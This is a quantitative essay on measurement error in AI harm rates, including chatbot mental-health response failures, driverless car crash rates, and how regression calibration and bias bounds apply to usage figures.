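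OpenAI's comparisons suggest a smaller improvement over GPT-4o. Clinicians who rated 630 responses found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the October GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If the October version fails 8 percent of the time, GPT-4o would fail $8/0.48 = 16.7$ percent of the time, not 60. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) reports that GPT-5 reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by "more than 25%" compared with GPT-4o. If the reduction was exactly 25 percent and the August GPT-5 failed 20 percent of the time, GPT-4o would have failed about 27 percent of the time.

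These comparisons mix different sets of conversations, and they can't both be right, since the first makes GPT-4o slightly better than the August GPT-5 and the second makes it worse. Still, we can see how much depends on the answer. Let $g$ be GPT-4o's share of poor responses and keep everything else as Mengesha and colleagues have it. The harm rate in 2025 divided by the rate in 2024 is

$$\frac{0.44\,g + 0.20 \times 0.20 + 0.36 \times 0.08}{g} = 0.44 + \frac{0.069}{g}.$$

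| GPT-4o's share of poor responses | Change in the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | −44% |
| 27% | −30% |
| 16.7% | −15% |
| 12.3% | None |

It is fairly certain that the rate fell. It did if GPT-4o was worse than the average of the versions that replaced it during 2025, and all of OpenAI's comparisons with the October version support that. The size of the fall is very uncertain and could easily be a third of the published figure.

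The estimate is also uncertain because the calculation assumes that Gemini and Character.AI improved as much as ChatGPT in August 2025, although neither switched to GPT-5. If they had stayed at 60 percent all year while ChatGPT improved as assumed, the overall fall would be about 30 percent. Some ChatGPT users also chose an older model over the default, although OpenAI had begun to route sensitive conversations to safer models.

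Later evidence shows that a model can do worse on tests without an observed decline in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that this model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm tests, yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the disparity. By May 2026, OpenAI was reporting that new safety features had improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39 percent in tests of difficult scenarios. An analyst who used such scores to extend the harm rate into 2026 would assume that real conversations improved by the same percentage.

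### How certain is "Mitigating"?

Mengesha and colleagues don't present their result as certain. They assign a weight of 58.6 percent to mitigating, 31.6 percent to unclassifiable and 9.8 percent to escalating, where "escalating" means that use and harm per use both rose.

These weights come from a simulation. Each of the four totals (exposure and harm in each year) has an uncertainty factor $u$, and the model gives the true value a 95 percent chance of lying between the estimate divided by $u$ and the estimate multiplied by $u$. They chose $u = 2$ for harm and $u = 1.5$ for exposure. The true value is

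$$X = W e^{\sigma Z}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\log u}{1.96},$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. This is the log-normal Berkson form described earlier, with the estimate as the median. It would bias a level, but the classification uses only the logarithms of ratios between the years.

The computer draws all four totals many times, independently of one another, and checks each time whether exposure and harm per exposure went up or down. A change of less than about 5 percent counts as flat. We can do the same calculation by hand, because the logarithm of a log-normal quantity is normal. The logarithm of the change in the harm rate has a mean of $\log 0.56 = -0.59$ and a standard deviation of

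$$\sqrt{2\,(0.354^2 + 0.207^2)} = 0.58,$$

where 0.354 and 0.207 are the values of $\sigma$ for harm and exposure. The 95 percent range for the change runs from a fall of 82 percent to a rise of 73 percent. The harm rate falls in 82.3 percent of draws, rises in 13.5 percent and stays flat in the rest. Exposure rises in practically all of them.

The published weight for mitigating is only 58.6 percent because Mengesha and colleagues apply a further adjustment that penalises disagreement between the draws. They subtract the share of draws where the rate rises from the share where it falls, $82.3 - 13.5 = 68.8$ percent, and make the classified categories sum to that figure. Dividing the 68.8 percent in the original proportions gives 59.1 percent for mitigating and 9.7 percent for escalating, and the remaining 31.2 percent becomes unclassifiable. These are within half a point of the published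 weights, a gap that rounded inputs or random draws could explain. In the model, the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation is above 80 percent, so it would be a mistake to read 58.6 percent as that probability.

A bigger problem is that the simulation draws harm and exposure independently. Harm is exposure multiplied by the share of poor responses, so if the user count is 30 percent too high, harm and exposure are both 30 percent too high. The simulation can instead pair a high value for harm with a low value for exposure. In about 11 percent of its draws for 2024, there are more conversations with poor responses than conversations in total.

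Suppose the factor of 2 for harm already includes the factor of 1.5 for exposure. On the log scale, the variance of harm is 0.125 and the variance of exposure is 0.043. The difference, 0.082, comes from the share of poor responses. It should be the entire variance of one year's harm rate, because the exposure error cancels when harm is divided by exposure. The simulation instead draws harm and exposure independently, so it counts the exposure error twice and gives a variance of 0.168, about twice as large.

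| Model | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 58.6% | 31.6% | 9.8% |
| Recalculated, independent draws | 59.1% | 31.2% | 9.7% |
| Exposure error shared by harm | 79.9% | 15.0% | 5.1% |

The result in the last row looks more certain only if the chosen factors are realistic. They imply that the share of poor responses is accurate to within a factor of about 1.75 in each year. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's own comparisons differ from the assumed 60 percent by factors of 2.2 and 3.6. If we set GPT-4o's share to 16.7 percent and leave the rest of the published model unchanged, the weight for "unclassifiable" rises to about 78 percent. The assumption about GPT-4o therefore affects the result more than the mistake about independence does, and in the opposite direction.

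The simulation can also use incident databases as a floor, since true harm can't be lower than recorded harm. The floor makes no difference here, because a search of the AI Incident Database gave a count of 2 for 2024 and at least 10,014 for 2025, far below the main estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million. Mengesha and colleagues note that the floor and the main estimate both rise, but this is weak support because almost all of the floor's increase comes from two broad reports. One of them is about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which may well be the statement that supplied the 0.15 percent. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor and removed duplicates and general stories, they were left with a harm count of 1 in 2024 and 4 in 2025, too few to infer anything about a rate.

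### Driverless cars, where the error doesn't cancel

Mengesha and colleagues apply the same method to driverless cars in an appendix, using an actual count of harms. Companies reported 537 crashes with injury or property damage to the road safety regulator NHTSA in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate, mainly from an industry association and Waymo's announcements, that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The rate therefore falls from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, or by 42 percent.

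That is almost the same fall as for chatbots, but an error in the denominator affects it quite differently. If Americans had only half as many relevant chatbot conversations in 2025 as estimated, the calculated number of poor responses would also halve, and the harm rate would stay at 0.33. If driverless cars drove only half as many miles that year as estimated, the number of crashes would still be 1,021, so the rate would be 10.9 per million miles and the cars would seem to have become more dangerous since 2024.

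The figure of 187 million miles is a rough estimate. Judging by its own milestones, Waymo had driven about 170 million miles in total by December 2025, close to the 170.7 million on its safety page. To include the other companies, Mengesha and colleagues divide by Waymo's share of all driverless miles. They estimate this share by averaging Waymo's share of the industry's miles as of May 2025 (about 49 percent) and its share of crash reports (68 percent). This gives about 300 million miles for all companies since driverless driving began, from which they subtract the miles before 2025.

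| Assumed Waymo share | Miles in 2025 | Crashes per million miles | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 234 million | 4.4 | −54% |
| 58.5%, the average | 187 million (published) | 5.4 | −42% |
| 68% | 137 million | 7.5 | −21% |

The 68 percent shouldn't be used to estimate mileage, because it is a share of crashes. It equals Waymo's share of miles only if Waymo has and reports as many crashes per mile as the other companies, which is part of what a harm rate is meant to measure. Using it also makes the denominator depend on the crash count. If Waymo became safer while the other companies didn't, its share of crashes would fall, the estimate of total miles would rise, and the other companies would seem to have driven more than they did. The 49 percent dates from May, and Waymo's share may have changed by December.

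The subtraction magnifies any remaining error. If the running total of 300 million miles is 10 percent too high, the entire excess of about 27 million miles falls in 2025, making that year's mileage 17 percent too high.

For the cars, drawing harm and exposure independently is mostly reasonable because the crash reports and the mileage come from separate sources. With an uncertainty factor of 1.1 for crashes and 1.5 for miles, the published weight for mitigating is 91 percent, and a hand calculation gives about 90 percent. Roughly 95 percent of the variance in the result comes from uncertainty in the miles.

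The published weights thus make the fall for cars look much more certain (91 percent) than the fall for chatbots (58.6 percent). Removing the shared exposure error from the chatbot estimate eliminates most of that difference, and the comparison then depends on whether one trusts an estimate of miles more than a set of response tests. I would trust the estimate of miles more. It could be wrong by about a quarter, but even with a Waymo share of 68 percent the crash rate fell by a fifth, and the numerator counts crashes that actually happened.

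## Correcting or bounding the error

To correct a usage figure, an analyst needs to know how reported usage relates to true usage for at least some products. Without that knowledge, the analyst can still bound the error in the harm rate.

### Regression calibration

The usual correction for classical error is regression calibration, which replaces each reported figure $W$ by the true exposure we would expect given that figure, $\hat{X} = E(X \mid W)$. In the running example, every product causes 10 harmful events a week per million users, but classical error has flattened the slope to 8. The analyst would proceed as follows:

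1. Find some products for which both the reported and the true usage are available. These are the validation data.
2. Fit a line that predicts true usage from reported usage. In millions of users, the line here is $\hat{X} = 20 + 0.8W$.
3. Calculate $\hat{X}$ for every product, including those whose true usage nobody knows.
4. Fit the harms to $\hat{X}$ instead of $W$, or divide them by it.

The flattened line was $200 + 8W$, and

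$$200 + 8W = 10\,(20 + 0.8W) = 10\,\hat{X},$$

so the slope is 10 again and the false intercept has gone. Separate rates come out right too. For example, products reported at 200 million users have a calibrated figure of 180 million and average 1,800 events.

This works because the calibrated figure has Berkson error, as the conversion with Bayes' theorem showed. The figure is still wrong for most individual products, typically by about 22 million users.

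Validation data can come from a second imperfect measurement if both measurements are unbiased and their errors are independent, as Boe, Shaw and colleagues explain in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*. Two web-traffic panels could therefore calibrate each other. In the running example, a line predicting one panel's figure from the other's would have a slope of 0.8, the same as the line predicting the true figure. But if the panels shared half of their error variance, perhaps because both miss the same kind of user, the slope would be 0.9 and the corrected harm rate only 8.9. If both panels missed a fifth of all users, comparing them would not reveal it.

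### What calibration requires

Boe and colleagues stress that the calibration equation must include the same additional variables as the harm model. In the earlier comparison of two equally dangerous groups, chatbots appeared to cause 200 more events a week than coding assistants with the same reported usage. Calibrating with a separate intercept for each group, $30 + 0.8W$ for chatbots and $10 + 0.8W$ for coding assistants, removes this gap. A single equation, about $11 + 0.89W$ if the groups are equally numerous, leaves it unchanged.

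The reverse mistake is to use a variable for calibration and then leave it out of the model of harm. Boe and colleagues show this with a study of potassium intake and high blood pressure among Hispanic and Latino Americans. Participants reported what they had eaten, and a subgroup also gave urine samples, which measure potassium without systematic error. With all variables in both equations, a 20 percent higher potassium intake was associated with an odds ratio for high blood pressure of 0.76 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 0.96). When the researchers dropped dietary supplement use from the health model but kept it in the calibration equation, the odds ratio moved to 0.90 (0.75 to 1.07), and the apparent protective effect was no longer statistically significant.

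The calibration equation must also be transportable, meaning that it holds for the products the analyst applies it to. Boe and colleagues therefore prefer validation data from within the study. That may be impossible for AI products if only small companies will reveal their true numbers. In *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction*, Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2026) worked out when an equation from an external study gives the right slope. If both studies measure exposure in the same way, the variance of true exposure must match after adjusting for the other variables in the model, but the mean and the shape of the distribution may differ.

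The correction depends heavily on the variance of true usage in the validation data. If the standard deviation there were 25 million instead of 50 million, the calibration line would have a slope of 0.5 and the "corrected" harm rate would be $8/0.5 = 16$, turning a 20 percent underestimate into a 60 percent overestimate. With a standard deviation of 100 million, the corrected rate would be 8.5, slightly better than the uncorrected 8. Li and colleagues conclude that calibration usually, but not always, has less bias than no correction.

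Their condition is enough for a slope, but a rate calculated by division also requires the validation products to have the right average usage. Suppose they had the right variance but averaged 200 million users instead of 100 million. The calibration line would be $40 + 0.8W$, and the slope of harms on calibrated usage would still be 10, but a product reported at 100 million would get a calibrated figure of 120 million and an apparent rate of 8.3.

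Calibration equations are estimates, but standard software treats them as exact. In the potassium study, including their uncertainty raised the standard error from 0.59 to 0.66. The difference could be much larger for AI, where there may be few products to validate. If an analyst studied 100 products and calibrated with 25 others, the 95 percent interval for the slope would run from 9.0 to 11.0 with the calibration equation's 0.8 treated as exact, and from 7.8 to 12.2 with its uncertainty included. One remedy is the bootstrap, in which a computer redraws both data sets at random at least 1,000 times and repeats the whole calculation each time. The spread of the results gives the standard error.

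Boe and colleagues recommend calibrating exposure on the scale that the outcome model uses, so a model with the logarithm of exposure needs the expected logarithm. This advice is right when the analyst estimates a coefficient for the logarithm. But a rate model fixes the offset's coefficient at one and treats harm as proportional to exposure itself, so the analyst should calculate $E(X \mid W)$ first and then take its logarithm. Averaging the logarithms gives an exposure close to the median rather than the mean, which makes the harm rate too high.

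### When a correction makes things worse

Corrections remove bias but add random error, and can make estimates less accurate overall. In *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling*, Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues (2026) gave several teams five simulated data sets with classical error and asked them to recover the relationship between exposure and disease, which was curved in four of the five. The teams did not know the true relationships. On average, regression calibration had about twice the squared error of an uncorrected analysis.

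Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) did best. The analyst must know the size of the error and then deliberately adds more of it. In the running example, the estimated slope is 8 with the original error, 6.7 with double the error variance and 5.7 with triple. Extending a smooth curve through these points back to zero error gives about 9.7, close to the true slope of 10.

Five data sets are too few to choose a method. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) reports the full comparison, with 1,500 data sets. SIMEX again performed best overall, and regression calibration did well with most ways of fitting the curve, but no method was best in every case. So anyone who suspects that harm rises faster than hours of use should try more than one correction. If the relationship is a straight line, the main difficulty is getting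 any validation data.

### A Berkson model for opioid deaths

Instead of calibrating the denominator first, Peterson and colleagues built its error into their model of opioid deaths in Georgia's 159 counties. In simplified form, the model is

$$Y \sim \text{Poisson}(r\,X\,\theta), \qquad \log X \sim N(\log W,\ \sigma^2),$$

where $r$ is a reference death rate, $X$ is the true population of an age group in a county, $W$ is the published estimate and $\theta$ is the relative risk in that group. The table gives the typical errors in the logarithm of the relative risk from their 50 simulated data sets, for all three sources of population figures.

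| Source of population figures | Population treated as exact | Berkson model |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's yearly estimates | 0.0209 | 0.0205 |
| WorldPop | 0.0522 | 0.0504 |
| American Community Survey | 0.0187 | 0.0254 |

The poor result with the American Community Survey is surprising, because Peterson and colleagues had simulated the true populations from that source.

In theory, there is little reason to expect a large gain, because dividing by a figure with Berkson error already gives the right rate on average. As in the Michigan study, the event counts also can't distinguish greater exposure from greater danger. A Berkson model should mainly improve the intervals, but it couldn't do so here because the intervals from both models already contained the true value at least 97 percent of the time.

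The simulation was also a weak test. The true relative risks differed between counties by only about 2 percent, so assigning every county the reference risk would have given a typical error of at most 0.018, smaller than any in the table.

The choice of model mattered far more with real deaths from 2020. For people aged 35 to 44 in Richmond County, the estimated relative risk was 3.86 with the Census Bureau's population estimate treated as exact and 0.76 with the Berkson model. Both calculations use the same number of deaths, so for the risk to be a fifth as high, the county would need about five times as many residents of that age as the bureau estimated, which is hard to believe. The bureau doesn't publish the size of the error in these estimates, so the model had to infer $\sigma$ partly from the deaths, and it apparently attributed a real excess risk to error in the population estimate.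 An analyst of AI harms who used such a model should therefore fix $\sigma$ from outside evidence about usage.

### Errors that calibration can't repair

Calibration is impossible if nobody outside the company knows the true usage of any comparable product, because the coverage ratio $R$ can't be determined from the harm count alone. The analyst also can't assume that the error is harmless. *Exposure measurement error correction in longitudinal studies with discrete outcomes* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes strict Berkson error as rare in practice.

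A shared error is equally hard to remove. Little, Hamada and Zablotska (2024), in *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration*, note that standard regression calibration ignores correlations between errors. They simulated radiation doses with large Berkson errors, both shared and individual. Regression calibration had little bias when cancer risk rose linearly with dose, but when the risk curved upwards, its prediction at a fairly high dose was off by about 60 percent. An extended version kept the bias within 30 percent. All the corrections in the comparison started from the right distribution of possible doses. If a company's user count contains an unknown share of duplicates, no statistical method can supply the corresponding distribution of possible user counts.

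Calibration also fails when the error is differential. If people who come to harm are more likely to delete their conversations, the remaining data underrepresent them, and a calibration equation fitted to those data will be biased.

### Bounds for one harm rate

When validation data are out of reach, researchers can set plausible limits on the error and report every result within them. This is known as quantitative bias analysis, and *Quantitative bias analyses to address measurement error in time-to-event endpoints* applies it to cancer patients for whom researchers can't collect a validation sample. For a harm rate, the calculation is simple. If $R$ lies between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, then

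$$\frac{Y/W}{R_{\max}} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \frac{Y/W}{R_{\min}},$$

before allowing for chance and for missing harms.

Take a chatbot with 100 million reported weekly users. In one week, the company's review of conversations on all its plans finds 1,000 harmful events, or 10 per million reported users. An analyst who wants the rate per person might set these limits:

- Between 5 and 25 percent of reported users are duplicates, which multiplies $R$ by 0.75 to 0.95.
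- The count omits business plans, whose users would add up to 10 percent, so $R$ is multiplied by 1.00 to 1.10.
- The count is three months old, and use has grown by between 0 and 50 percent a year, which multiplies $R$ by 1.00 to 1.11.
- Users deleted up to 20 percent of the harmful conversations before the review.

| Allowances included | Harmful events per million people |
|---|---|
| Chance alone (95% Poisson interval) | 9.4 to 10.6 |
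| Duplicates | 9.9 to 14.2 |
| Duplicates and business plans | 9.0 to 14.2 |
| Duplicates, business plans and growth | 8.1 to 14.2 |
| All of these and deleted conversations | 8.1 to 17.7 |

Each row below the first also allows for chance. The full range is eight times as wide as the Poisson interval. If each event involves a different person, the range still rules out a claim that the chatbot harms only 5 people per million, or as many as 25. It is too wide to show whether the chatbot exceeds a limit of 11 per million.

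The extremes occur only if every error pushes the result in the same direction. If the analyst treats all values within the limits as equally likely and independent, 95 percent of the results lie between about 10 and 15. That range looks more useful, but there may be no evidence for the extra assumptions it requires. It would be sensible to publish both ranges.

Bounds on a trend should account for $R$ being partly the same in both periods. Suppose the reported rate falls by 20 percent in a year. If $R$ could take any value from 0.75 to 0.95 in each year, regardless of its value in the other, the true change could be anything from a fall of 37 percent to a rise of 1 percent. If the analyst has good reason to think that $R$ changed by no more than 5 percent, the true fall was between about 16 and 24 percent, whatever the level of $R$. When the rates for 50 countries all use a single company's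 figure, the analyst should apply the same company-wide factor to all of them in each scenario.

Another approach is to calculate how large an error would have to be to overturn a finding. For the Peruvian study of social support and depression, VanderWeele and Li calculate that depression would have to change the odds of reporting low support by a factor of only 1.03 to make the association statistically insignificant, under their assumptions. The same method can test a company's safety claim. For duplicate accounts to explain a 20 percent fall in harm per user, their share would have to rise from, say, 10 to 28 percent, since $0.72/0.90 = 0.8$. The company should be able to show whether the share rose that much.

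### What a company would have to publish

Narrower limits require facts that only the company has. The easiest to provide is a full definition of a user, including the counting window, the date, and which plans, countries and ages are counted. When the definition changes, the company should publish counts under both definitions for the same few months. The ratio of the two counts shows how much of any change in the harm rate comes from the new definition.

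To estimate duplicates, an independent auditor could draw a random sample of $n$ accounts active in one week and find out how many active accounts the owner of each one has. If the owner of account $i$ has $k_i$ of them, the number of people per account is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k_i}.$$

For example, if 70 percent of the sampled accounts belong to people with one account and 30 percent to people with two, the estimate is $0.70 + 0.30/2 = 0.85$ people per account. With 2,000 accounts, the sampling error would be about 0.01 either way. Refusals and false answers would probably cause larger errors, and shared accounts would need a separate adjustment. People who use a chatbot without logging in are even harder to count, because the auditor cannot contact them. A panel of volunteers who let researchers record activity on their devices could help estimate how many such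 users there are.

If harm rises faster than use, outsiders need more than the average number of hours per user. For each band of weekly use, such as under one hour or more than 20 hours, the company would need to publish the number of people, their total hours and the number of harmful events. Outsiders could then check whether harm per hour is constant instead of assuming it.

Counts of harm and use should also come from the same logs, with the same plans, dates and exclusions. If the company has to remove deleted conversations or banned accounts, it could record how much use and how much detected harm each exclusion removes, which gives the shares $u$ and $h$ in the earlier formula. It would have to do this before deleting the data. For harms that software detects, readers also need the share of real cases the software misses and the share of its alarms that are false.

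### Privacy and commercial secrets

Privacy is a strong objection to releasing linked records. A file that connects a person's accounts to conversations about suicide would be dangerous if it leaked, and some people use a chatbot without an account so that nobody can identify them. However, none of the calculations above requires making such a file public. The auditor can ask a small sample of users for consent, never look at what they wrote, and publish only the estimated ratio. People in distress may be less willing to consent, so the sample could underrepresent the users who matter most.

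Totals for small groups can also reveal something about individuals, so a company could add random noise to them, as census offices do. *How does noise protection affect the accuracy of life expectancy* (2025) finds that such noise in European population statistics has a negligible effect on simple rates unless its variance is about as large as the number of events. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 events would raise the relative uncertainty of a count of 1,000 only from 3.16 to 3.20 percent, but that of a count of 10 from 32 to 59 percent. National rates would therefore stay about as precise, while rates for teenagers in a small country might become much less precise. If the company published the variance of the noise, analysts could also correct for it, but they can't correct for an unknown share of duplicates.

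The commercial objection to publishing detailed usage data is that it helps competitors and might unsettle investors. The distribution of hours could show how much a company depends on a few heavy users, and an audit might lower a well-known user count. Most of this information loses its commercial value with time, so delaying publication by six or twelve months would protect the company and do little damage to research on long-term trends. A delay would be a poor compromise for a new model that might be causing harm now, but the company could give the current figures to a regulator in confidence.

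A company also puts itself at a disadvantage if it is the only one to publish honest user figures. If its audit finds 85 people for every 100 reported users, its harm rate rises by 18 percent, while a competitor that publishes no audit keeps its understated rate. This seems a better argument for applying the same rules to every large company than for keeping the figures secret.
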